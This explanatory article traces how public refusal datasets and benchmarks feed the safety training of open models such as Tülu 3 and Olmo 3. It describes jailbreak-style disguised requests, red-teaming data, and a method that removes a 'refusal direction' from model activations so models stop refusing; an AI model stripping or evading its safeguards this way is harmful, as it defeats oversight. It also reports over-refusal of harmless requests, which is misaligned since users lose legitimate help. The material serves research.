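# How public refusal datasets shape the refusal behavior of later language models

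## What are refusal datasets, and how do they teach a model to refuse?

A refusal dataset is a public collection of requests that developers and researchers use to train a language model to decline harmful requests, or to test whether it does. Some datasets contain only requests, while others pair each request with a response, usually written by another language model. The first and longest part of a language model's training only makes it good at continuing text, so developers train it to decline requests afterwards. Since 2022 they have been able to download data for this, first from the AI company Anthropic and later from university groups and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

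For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made a training example from the question "How do I break into a house?" They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo turn the question into an instruction ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") and write a reply. The reply apologizes, declines because breaking in is against the law, and offers help with something legal instead. Training on this example makes the model more likely to give that reply to that instruction. The hope is that the model will also reply similarly to other requests for help with a crime.

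The weeds question is their example of a harmless request that a model may refuse after too much of this training, because it looks a bit like a harmful one. A record that teaches the model to answer would pair the question with ordinary gardening advice. Harmless requests worded like harmful ones are called contrast prompts, and some later datasets contain many thousands of them. Both records have the same form, a request followed by the desired reply, and neither is labeled to show which feature of the request determined the reply.

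### Where refusal data enters training

Developers train a modern assistant in stages, and refusal data can enter at every stage. Pretraining on a huge body of mostly web text produces a base model, which only continues text. Refusals can enter unintentionally at this stage because web text includes published datasets and chat logs. Mid-training continues the process on a smaller, selected mixture, which often includes instruction data and any refusals it contains.

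In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Records like the burglary one are used at this stage, but a model can also learn to refuse from other data. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails. One such model, Vicuna, refuses to explain how to kill someone.

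The SFT objective is short enough to write out. Let $x$ be the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the recorded response. For each record, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token, given the request and the response so far. The sum runs over the response only, so the model earns nothing for predicting the request. Suppose the recorded reply starts with "I'm" and the model gives that token a probability of 1 percent. The token then adds 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90 percent, it adds about 0.1.

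The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each token of the recorded reply. It has no term for harm, and the same formula applies to gardening advice and to an apology. A model that would have refused sensibly in different words can still score badly. If the trained model does distinguish requests about burglary from requests about weeding, it learned to because some feature of the requests predicted the right kind of reply across many records, and the formula doesn't specify which feature.

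Preference tuning works on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked one. In the helpfulness task they picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task they were red teaming, meaning that they tried to provoke harmful output, and there they picked the *more* harmful reply, so that the conversation went steadily downhill. The researchers then trained a preference model to give each reply a score $s$, fitted so that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

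$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own replies and training adjusts it so that its replies score higher. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the scoring model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written refusals, but it can still use refusal data, both as prompts for the assistant to answer and as pairs for training the scoring model.

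A preference pair records only that one reply was less bad than another, and both may be poor. Bai and colleagues themselves thought that letting conversations go downhill was good for exploring bad behavior but "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". Bianchi and colleagues decided against using Anthropic's data as it was for supervised fine-tuning because the replies to malicious questions were often generic and contained no reasonable refusal. They kept the questions and had new replies written.

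### What the public collections contain

Public refusal datasets come as prompts alone, prompts with responses, preference pairs, and benchmarks. These categories aren't fixed, since anyone with a chatbot can turn a list of prompts into a training set in an afternoon by generating responses to them.

AdvBench is close to a pure list of prompts. Zou and colleagues released it in 2023 to test automated attacks on chatbots. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) reports that it holds 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings of text, which an "uncensored" version of Vicuna generated from a few examples written by Zou's team.

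Anthropic's red-team data contain conversations and ratings, though later projects have often used them as a list of prompts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers. Each attack is a conversation, usually of one to four turns, and the worker who wrote it rated its success from 0 to 4. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks.

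Of the datasets that pair prompts with responses, the one by Bianchi and colleagues is small and the Allen Institute's WildJailbreak is large. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak's four types of record. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plainly harmful requests and 50,050 contrast prompts. Language models then disguised requests of both types with tricks that real users had tried on chatbots, producing 82,728 disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and 78,706 harmless requests that only look like jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the plain harmful requests, and the dataset reuses them for the disguised versions, so several records can share one refusal. CoCoNot, also a 2024 release from the Allen Institute, covers more reasons to decline, including false premises and missing necessary information.

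Besides Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) comparisons, the best-known preference collection is BeaverTails, from Peking University. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the opening questions of red-team conversations, had the small model Alpaca-7B answer each several times, and paid more than 70 crowdworkers to judge the answers. The reported total of 333,963 labeled question-answer pairs includes repeat judgments of the same pair. The dataset has 99,734 distinct pairs and 16,851 distinct prompts. The workers labeled 55 percent of the pairs unsafe, so a developer who trained a model on all the answers would be training it to comply.

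A benchmark adds a scoring procedure to its prompts. *HarmBench* (2024) aims to make attacks and defenses comparable across papers, and its first release tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Its 510 harmful behaviors consist of 200 ordinary text requests, 100 that come with a supporting context, 100 about copyright and 110 that involve images. *XSTest* (2023) instead tests whether models wrongly refuse safe prompts, such as how to "kill time" or where to "shoot a photo", and includes unsafe prompts for comparison.

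WildGuardMix differs somewhat from other refusal datasets because Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built it to train a classifier, not an assistant. In *WildGuard*, they gathered prompts from several sources, had a range of models write both a refusal and a compliant answer to many of the machine-written prompts, and labeled the results. Even so, the dataset contains thousands of requests paired with refusals.

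| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of prompts | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 2022 | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Crowdworkers | Anthropic models |
| Anthropic red-team data | 2022 | 38,961 conversations | Crowdworkers | Four types of Anthropic model |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 333,963 labeled pairs; 361,903 preference comparisons | Anthropic red-team data and one other set | Alpaca-7B |
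| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs set | 2023 | 2,000 records | Anthropic red-team data, reworded by GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| AdvBench | 2023 | About 500 instructions and 500 strings | An uncensored Vicuna model | None |
| XSTest | 2023 | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | Researchers | None |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 behaviors | Researchers | None |
| CoCoNot | 2024 | About 1,000 test prompts, plus training data | Mostly language models | Language models |
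| WildGuardMix | 2024 | About 92,000 labeled items | GPT-4, real chat logs, Anthropic HH and red-team data | Several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| WildJailbreak | 2024 | About 262,000 records | GPT-4 and Mixtral, with tricks from real chat logs | GPT-3.5 |

The last two columns matter most for what follows. BeaverTails, the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs set and WildGuardMix all include questions from Anthropic's red-team data, and WildGuardMix also includes part of the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data. A fair share of what open models have learned to refuse may therefore come from topics that about 50 crowdworkers thought of in 2022. The responses also have a narrow origin, since GPT-3.5 wrote them for both of the SFT sets whose construction is described above. These links between datasets are documented, but showing that a particular later model trained on any of this data requires separate evidence.

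### How many there are, and how few get used

In the fullest count, *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues found 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024. Not all of them concern refusal; 33 test for social bias, for example. Of the 144, 112 are for evaluation only, and just six consist of good example conversations made for training. Developers who want free demonstrations of how to refuse have therefore had little to choose from, which is one reason to expect the same few datasets to recur.

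New datasets also increasingly reuse old ones. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets reused existing data, and in 2024, 34 of 59 did. *RedBench*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, continues the practice by pooling 37 earlier datasets into 29,362 prompts.

Röttger and colleagues then checked which open datasets developers reported results on for the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries of a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen releases reported some safety evaluation, and 11 of those relied at least partly on private data. The 29 releases used only 14 open datasets in total, six of them just once. The most common were TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, with eight uses, and BBQ, a test of social bias, with six. Anthropic's red-team data and two other datasets followed with three uses each. These figures cover only the pre-release testing that developers chose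 to report in 2024. They don't cover training, about which developers disclose much less.

### How researchers measure refusal

Any claim about the effect of these datasets depends on counting refusals, which is not trivial. Von Recum and colleagues define a refusal as a reply that partly or completely declines the instruction. They separate refusals where the model *should not* comply, as with the burglary guide, from those where it *cannot*, as when a text-only model is asked for a picture. They formalize refusal with two functions. The first, which evaluators compute, takes the request and the reply and returns 1 if the reply is a refusal. The second, which a model implicitly learns during training, takes only the request and any standing instructions from the developer, and predicts whether a refusal should follow.

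Two rates summarize a model's refusal behavior. The harmful compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. HarmBench supplies a classifier for measuring it, a fine-tuned language model that detects whether a reply provides the harmful material requested. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and papers usually measure it with XSTest. The two rates need to be read together because a model can reach a harmful compliance rate of zero by refusing every request, including harmless ones.

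A harm detector can't identify refusals. Rao and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process?", a routine programming question. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless text, so a harm label doesn't distinguish them. Early studies often searched replies for stock phrases. Bianchi and colleagues, in one of their tests, counted replies that began with "No" or "I am sorry". This method misses refusals with unusual wording and wrongly counts replies that apologize first and then comply.

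Refusal classifiers, which are models trained to label replies as refusal or compliance, detect refusals better than keyword searches do. On replies to XSTest prompts, Rao and colleagues measured an F1 score of 71 for a keyword search (F1 combines missed refusals and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). Their own classifier, WildGuard, scored 93, and a prompted GPT-4 scored 98. People also agree fairly well on what counts as a refusal, and better than they agree on harm, so labels for whether a model refused are more reliable than labels for whether it should have. In the same work, three annotators' agreement beyond chance was 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal, 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was harmful.

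Researchers can also look inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models of that period and recorded the internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

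$$\mathbf{r} = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

From the candidates at different layers and positions they kept the one vector that worked best as a control on refusal. This is the refusal direction. When they removed it, by subtracting from every activation $\mathbf{x}$ its component along $\mathbf{r}$ (with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1),

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

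the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

The experiment shows that the direction controls refusal in those models, but not that it represents harm as such. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general instruction set. Public refusal data therefore helped define the direction used to study refusal, as well as the refusal behavior itself.

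### Three suspected effects

Models may learn surface cues, which are features of wording or grammar that go with harmful requests in the data but don't make a request harmful. A model can lower the SFT loss using any feature that predicts the reply, so relying on a word like "kill" might work as well as understanding what the user wants. XSTest attributes false refusals to this reliance on surface cues, which it calls lexical overfitting. Contrast prompts are the standard remedy, but it is unclear how much they teach a model to recognize harm and how much they only teach it more exceptions.

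Refusals may also become similar across laboratories. If several developers fine-tune on replies that GPT-3.5 wrote, their models could all inherit its apologies, reasons and blind spots. Similar refusals would be only weak evidence of a shared refusal dataset, though, because laboratories also face similar laws and complaints, and their pretraining text contains many of the same published chat logs.

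Finally, safety tests may stop measuring what they were built to measure. Test prompts are as easy to download as training prompts, and even a developer who never trains on a benchmark can train on prompts modeled on it. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix both model their contrast prompts on XSTest's categories. If a model scores higher on XSTest after training on either set, the improvement could reflect better judgment about harmless requests in general or familiarity with the kinds of prompts XSTest uses.

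## Which later models are known to have been fine-tuned on them?

The clearest cases are models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published their training data. In 2024 it fine-tuned its Tülu 3 models on CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. It then reused most of the same requests for the instruct (assistant) versions of its OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models. A few other developers name a public refusal dataset as a source but have not released the records they trained on. There is almost no public evidence about whether today's leading closed models were fine-tuned on these datasets.

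### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence that a model was fine-tuned on a refusal dataset is a published set of training records that includes it. Readers can count the records, look at the replies and find out what the developer changed. The evidence is weaker when the developer names the dataset but keeps the training records private. Readers then know where some of the requests came from, but not how many remained after filtering or whether the original replies were kept. A vague description such as "public safety data" could refer to many datasets, so it doesn't establish that any particular one was used, and many developers disclose nothing.

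Each grade applies to only one stage of a model's training. For example, Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture is public, but Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and Meta has not published the training data for those.

Similar behavior isn't on this scale at all. A model that declines in the words of a public dataset may have learned them elsewhere.

### Three datasets in Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a complete fine-tuning recipe in *Tülu 3* and release the data, code and models. Of the 939,344 prompts in the SFT mixture, 10,983 come from CoCoNot, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 50,000 from WildJailbreak, for a total of 110,983, or 11.8 percent. The mixture contains three times as many mathematics problems as prompts from these three datasets.

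The 11.8 percent is the share of prompts that come from refusal datasets, not the share of refusals, because all three datasets include requests the model should answer. About half of the prompts in the full WildJailbreak dataset are harmless by design. If the sample kept that proportion, about 25,000 of the 50,000 records in it train the model to comply. Only some of CoCoNot's requests are unsafe, while others leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, have no settled answer or treat the model as human.

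Before adding the datasets to their training data, Lambert and colleagues removed 0.7 percent of WildJailbreak's records and 1.1 percent of WildGuardMix's because they overlapped with the team's own safety tests. They also used only a sample of each dataset, so the WildJailbreak portion is about a fifth of the original.

Many of the replies are new as well. The developers generally kept an existing reply if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written it. If a weaker model had written the reply, or if there was none, GPT-4o wrote a new one. They give WildGuardMix as an example of a dataset with weaker replies. Its training part has 86,759 items, of which the *WildGuard* paper counts 48,783 as prompts alone and 37,976 as prompts with a response. A sample of 50,000 must therefore include at least 12,000 requests for which GPT-4o wrote the first reply. Under the same rule, GPT-4o presumably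 also replaced the refusals that GPT-3.5 wrote for WildJailbreak, though the developers don't say so explicitly.

The three datasets also supplied 15 percent of the prompts for preference tuning (63,695 of 425,145), though not every prompt was used for both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the developers collected replies from four models in a pool of open and proprietary models. For some prompts, one of the replies came from Tülu 3's own SFT version. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average rating became the chosen reply, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected reply.

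None of the four ratings measures harmlessness, so whether a refusal scored higher than a compliant answer depended on how GPT-4o applied scales meant to measure other qualities. The last training stage, reinforcement learning, used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and no refusal data.

### From Tülu 3 to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

OLMo 2's developers followed the Tülu 3 recipe to turn their own base models into assistants. The SFT mixture for the 7B and 13B versions has 939,104 prompts, 240 fewer than Tülu 3's. Tülu 3's mixture includes 240 records of "hardcoded" prompts with hand-written answers, so the developers most likely dropped those and kept everything else, including all 110,983 safety prompts.

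A later, smaller mixture for the 1B and 32B versions has 866,138 prompts and leaves out synthetic records that mention a training cutoff date. The developers had noticed that such records were associated with invented cutoff dates and with replies that open "As an AI language model", a stock phrase of earlier chatbots that had apparently carried over through the data.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents two kinds of assistant. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both were trained on the three datasets in SFT and again in preference tuning. The counts below are numbers of prompts, and the shares are calculated from the totals the developers report.

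| Model and stage | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | Share of all prompts | Source of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 10,983 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 11.8% | GPT-4o, or the original author |
| Tülu 3, preference tuning | 10,983 | 26,356 | 26,356 | 15.0% | A pool of models, rated by GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 4.0% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT | 9,549 | 36,673 | 40,002 | 3.8% | DeepSeek R1 |
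| Olmo 3 Think, preference tuning | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 5.9% | Two Qwen3 models |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 5.1% | Earlier replies, with GPT-4.1 replacing older models |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference tuning | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 10.3% | Two Qwen3 models, plus a pool rated by GPT-4.1 |

Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data contains 110,295 prompts from the three datasets, 688 fewer than Tülu 3's. The full mixture is more than twice as large as Tülu 3's, at 2,152,112 prompts, so the three datasets make up less than half the share they did in Tülu 3.

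The developers of Olmo 3 Think reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts and generated new reasoning and answers with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They then filtered out records with incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other AI developers, or Chinese political values in the reasoning. None of the filters they list checks whether R1 refused the harmful requests. Olmo 3 Think therefore learned which requests to refuse largely from R1's responses, and DeepSeek has not released the data behind R1's refusal behavior.

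The developers trained Olmo 3 Instruct from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think rather than from the base model, because this improved its benchmark scores. Its training therefore covered most of these requests twice, first with R1's answers and then with replies written largely by OpenAI models. For the second round, the developers replaced replies from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Replies that GPT-4o wrote for Tülu 3 may have remained, so identifying the source of a particular refusal requires checking the released file.

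The preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think follow a simpler rule than Tülu 3's. The chosen reply always comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected reply from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. The developers call this delta learning, based on the idea that the gap in quality between the two replies matters more than the quality of either. That makes sense for mathematics, where the large model is nearly always better, but the rule includes no check on which reply handled a harmful request better. If the small model refused and the large one complied, training on the pair would favor compliance. Olmo 3 Instruct uses similar pairs, along with others in which GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst of several replies.

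Some of the safety prompts may also have been used in reinforcement learning. The list of sources for that stage includes none of the three datasets, but 7,129 of the prompts for Think and 18,955 of those for Instruct came from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, which contains all three. Olmo 3 was also trained on Tülu 3 data earlier, during mid-training.

Across this family of models, the requests have stayed much the same while the replies have changed repeatedly. Some of the requests may be older than the datasets that contain them. For example, a question that a crowdworker wrote for Anthropic in 2022 could have been included in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs set, where GPT-3.5-turbo reworded it, and then in WildGuardMix, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Every step in that sequence is documented, but not how many questions went through all of them. The original refusal would not have been kept. If Olmo 3 declines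 a request in the same words as GPT-3.5, its descent from WildJailbreak is a poor explanation, because the developers set out to replace the GPT-3.5 replies.

### Other documented cases

Microsoft's 2024 report on its small Phi-3 models names two public sources for safety tuning, Anthropic's HH comparisons and BeaverTails. Microsoft modified both along the lines of Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, since many of their replies are unfit for a model to imitate, and added in-house data. If it kept the questions and replaced the replies, as Bianchi's team did for Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, then Phi-3 was trained on topics from Anthropic's crowdworkers and refusals from another source. This is a guess, because Microsoft didn't release the final data. Its description of the in-house data is also too vague to connect it to any public dataset.

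Aurora-M, an open multilingual model also from 2024, has a similar history. Its developers had GPT-4 answer prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, and many of the answers are evasive. The Safety-Tuned LLaMAs set, made a year earlier, also paired one company's prompts with refusals from another company's model.

NVIDIA released most of the training data for a more recent model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the downloads, which include collections of new SFT and reinforcement learning datasets. Anyone can search the released data to confirm that a dataset is present, but failing to find it doesn't rule it out, because it could be in the data NVIDIA didn't release.

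| Model | Grade of evidence | Public refusal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Released mixture | CoCoNot, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | Released mixture | The same three, via Tülu 3 |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | Released mixture | The same three, via Tülu 3 |
| Phi-3 | Named by the developer, with a vaguely described in-house part | Anthropic HH, BeaverTails |
| Aurora-M | Named by the developer | Anthropic red-team data |
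| Current Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Nothing disclosed | Unknown |

The list of models known to have been fine-tuned on these datasets is short and almost certainly incomplete. The Tülu 3 mixture has been available for download since 2024. A developer who uses all of it trains on more than 110,000 safety prompts without having chosen any of them, and might report only "Tülu 3" as a source.

### Refusals that come with other data

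Counting prompts from refusal datasets misses the refusals in general instruction data, such as chat logs in which the chatbot declined a request. *WildTeaming at Scale* combined WildJailbreak with the general mixture of Tulu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. That mixture includes ShareGPT and several sets of machine-written replies. The researchers removed records containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" from it, because leftover refusals could have taught the model to contradict itself. About 300,000 records remained. This filter would have missed refusals in less familiar wording.

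Lambert and colleagues left ShareGPT out of Tülu 3 for legal reasons, because users had shared those chats without agreeing to their use in training. They instead used WildChat, another collection of real conversations, and took 100,000 prompts from the part that GPT-4 had answered. Any refusals in GPT-4's replies were included unless another filter removed them. The developers list these records as general data in their table. Olmo 3 Instruct's training data for tool use also includes deliberate refusals, for cases where the model lacks a tool or information it needs. None of these refusals are counted in the 11.8 or 5.1 percent.

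Audits of such data have so far focused more on the kinds of refusal than on their number. Von Recum and colleagues labeled more than 8,600 examples from public fine-tuning and preference datasets by type of refusal, but their labels don't give the refusal rate of any particular mixture. To measure Tülu 3's rate, someone would have to run a refusal classifier over all 939,344 replies, which are public.

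### How lineage graphs are built

The links above come from reading reports one by one. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) automated that work for post-training data in general. It presents a lineage graph in which each node is a dataset and each arrow runs from a source to a dataset that drew on it. For instance, an arrow from WildGuardMix to the Tülu 3 mixture would mean that the mixture drew on WildGuardMix.

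They started from 83 popular text datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face, covering general instructions, mathematics, code and science. A set of AI agents then processed each dataset in turn:

1. One step confirms that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and sets its release date, using the date of the accompanying paper if that is earlier.
2. Agents collect the dataset's documentation page along with any papers, code repositories and blog posts it links to.
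3. Further agents search this material for sources that actually went into the dataset, and set aside benchmarks and comparisons that the text only mentions. For each source they record its name, how the dataset used it, a confidence level and the supporting passage.
4. Another agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to Hugging Face entries and deletes impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset built from it. The sources then join the queue, and the process repeats.

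Tracing stops at datasets that have no known source or were released before 2020. People review the low-confidence links. The graph grew from the 83 starting points to 430 datasets and 971 links.

In the graph, depth roughly measures how many generations of sources lie behind a dataset. Mathematics datasets have an average depth of 2.92, while general datasets average 1.05. The route from Anthropic's red-team data to Olmo 3 has five steps, so at least some refusal data has been reused more times than is typical even for mathematics data.

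Combining datasets that share a source produces hidden duplicates. In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1 percent of records were exact duplicates from overlapping sources. The highest rate was 46.48 percent, in open-instruct-v1. It draws on an early dataset, Self-Instruct, both directly and through Alpaca, which also drew on it.

Li and colleagues counted records as duplicates only if the instruction, input and output all matched. That test would miss most of the reuse in the Tülu family, because the same request with R1's answer in place of GPT-4o's would count as a new record. For refusal data, counting repeated prompts would be more informative.

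Their contamination check compared only prompts. It found questions from five benchmarks in 19 training datasets, and the graph showed how some of them got there. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark (37.95 percent), although its makers never added the benchmark. The problems came from two earlier datasets that had added them directly.

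TruthfulQA matters more here than the other four benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues found it more often than any other test in developers' safety reporting, and UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains 811 of its 817 questions. Lambert and colleagues had already noticed the overlap and used a version of UltraFeedback without those questions.

The graph is a limited guide to refusal data because safety is not one of its four domains, so refusal datasets can appear only as parts of broader mixtures. The Tülu 3 mixture is one of the 83 starting points, and the agents found 18 direct sources for it. Lambert and colleagues' own table lists 19 for SFT, one of which is the small set of hand-written prompts, so the method evidently works well when the documentation is this good.

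It can't find a source that a developer left out or concealed, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Where a dataset is described only as "based on" another, the agent infers the relation from context or defaults to "direct inclusion". A reader who looks only at the arrows could mistake such a vague description for evidence that one dataset contains the other. Because every node is a dataset, the graph can trace how refusal data reached a mixture, but finding out which models trained on that mixture still requires reading the developers' reports.

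### What is unknown about closed models

Lambert and colleagues found that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in November 2024 had publicly available post-training data. Some had downloadable weights, but weights alone don't reveal which examples a model was fine-tuned on.

Anthropic trained its 2022 assistants on the HH comparisons, as Bai and colleagues describe. This is the only documented case among closed developers. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the training data for current Claude models still includes any of those records, and OpenAI and Google have not disclosed whether they have used any public refusal dataset.

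The data is free to download, and a large company could include it as a small part of a much larger collection. But large companies also employ their own red teams and have records of real misuse, so they have less need for 50,000 requests generated by GPT-4. Neither argument is evidence about whether a particular model was trained on the data.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are all documented as having generated replies for the public safety data described above, and developers have trained open models on many of those replies. OpenAI's models have therefore helped determine how several open models refuse, whether or not OpenAI has ever trained on a public refusal dataset.

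## How do refusals get into pretraining and mid-training data?

Refusals reach a base model in three ways. Developers reuse fine-tuning data in mid-training, some researchers deliberately write refusals for pretraining, and web crawls pick up refusals that chatbots gave their users. Public records document the first two. Refusals from the web very likely get in too, but their number is much harder to establish. A model can learn to refuse before its developer fine-tunes it, so a list of its fine-tuning datasets can miss some of the refusals it learned from.

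### Fine-tuning data in Olmo 3's mid-training

The Olmo 3 base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on another 100 billion. According to *Olmo 3*, 1.1 billion of the mid-training tokens, in about 1.45 million documents, came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. The base models had therefore trained on a large sample of Tülu 3's requests and replies before their own supervised fine-tuning began.

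The Olmo team drew this sample from a pool of 1.95 million documents, about twice the size of the released Tülu 3 mixture. The pool is larger because it includes examples that Tülu 3's developers created and then filtered out. The Olmo team also removed the special markers between chat turns and separated the messages with blank lines instead. In trials, models trained on the markers during mid-training kept printing them, and the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, fell from 49 to 0. Any refusal in this data therefore appears as ordinary text, with a request followed by a blank line and an apology.

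Tülu 3's mixture includes CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and neither the larger pool nor the new format would remove them. But the description of the sample gives no breakdown by source, so it's unclear whether the safety prompts and their refusals stayed in.

It also doesn't support an estimate of the number of refusal tokens. Tülu 3's 11.8 percent share of safety prompts can't be applied to the 1.1 billion tokens, because it is a share of prompts, not of refusals or tokens, and it describes the released mixture, which is only about half the size of the pool. The mid-training data is public, so running a refusal classifier on it could provide a count.

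The developers had reasons unrelated to refusal for including this data. They compared a mid-training mixture that contained instruction data and reasoning traces (worked-out thinking that other models wrote) with one that contained neither. With the added data, the average score on their tests for base models rose from 48.8 to 50.7. Scores improved in every group of tasks, which cover question answering, mathematics and code, but none of the groups measures refusal. A developer can therefore unintentionally teach a base model to refuse by adding data meant to improve other abilities.

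The reasoning traces are another possible source of refusals. About 6.5 billion tokens of the mixture come from existing collections of traces, which the developers checked for safety and filtered for overt references to being a language model. That filter would catch a refusal that opens "As an AI", but a plain "I can't help with that" could pass through it.

### RefuseWeb and deliberate refusals in pretraining

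Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, put refusals into pretraining data on purpose. They argue that fine-tuning only suppresses harmful behavior that a model has already picked up, so that a little more training can bring it back. One of their remedies is RefuseWeb, a public collection of refusal dialogues made from harmful web pages. They built it as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini rates a sample of pages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, on a scale from 0 (safest) to 5. Two cheaper classifiers then score pages in bulk, and each page gets the higher of its two scores, so that few harmful pages slip through.
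2. The researchers select the pages that score 4 or 5.
3. A language model turns each page into a conversation in which a user asks for something harmful, such as help with malware, fraud or harassment.
4. The assistant in the conversation refuses. The instructions are to acknowledge the request without judging the user, say clearly that it can't help, explain briefly what is wrong with the request, offer an alternative where one fits, and stay respectful.
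5. During tokenization, the researchers replace the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher, which adds variety.

The topics in RefuseWeb come from web pages rather than from Anthropic's crowdworkers or requests that GPT-4 made up. Its refusals follow a familiar pattern of declining, giving a reason and offering something else, as does the reply about burglary in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs set.

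RefuseWeb was one part of a larger training recipe. The researchers also rewrote mildly harmful pages (scores 1 to 3) as educational text and used Llama 3.1 8B to turn the RefuseWeb dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data, then gave all of them the same basic instruction tuning, which included WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The finished model, SafeLM, was therefore also fine-tuned on public refusal datasets.

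Right after instruction tuning, all the models had harmful compliance rates near zero, so the rates didn't distinguish them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K math problems and measured the rates again, because even harmless training like this tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance rate after training on math |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
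| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With mildly harmful pages rewritten | 33.6% |
| The same, plus RefuseWeb | 25.1% |
| The same, plus the moral articles | 20.0% |

Adding RefuseWeb lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points, and also inserting a warning tag into harmful passages brought it down to about 8 percent. The 8.5-point drop is fairly direct evidence that refusals in pretraining data can affect a model after two later rounds of fine-tuning. However, the researchers added the datasets in a fixed order and didn't report a model that had RefuseWeb without the rewritten pages, so the size of the drop may depend on what was already in the mixture. The test also measures only how well refusals of harmful requests survive, so a model could score better by refusing more requests of every kind.

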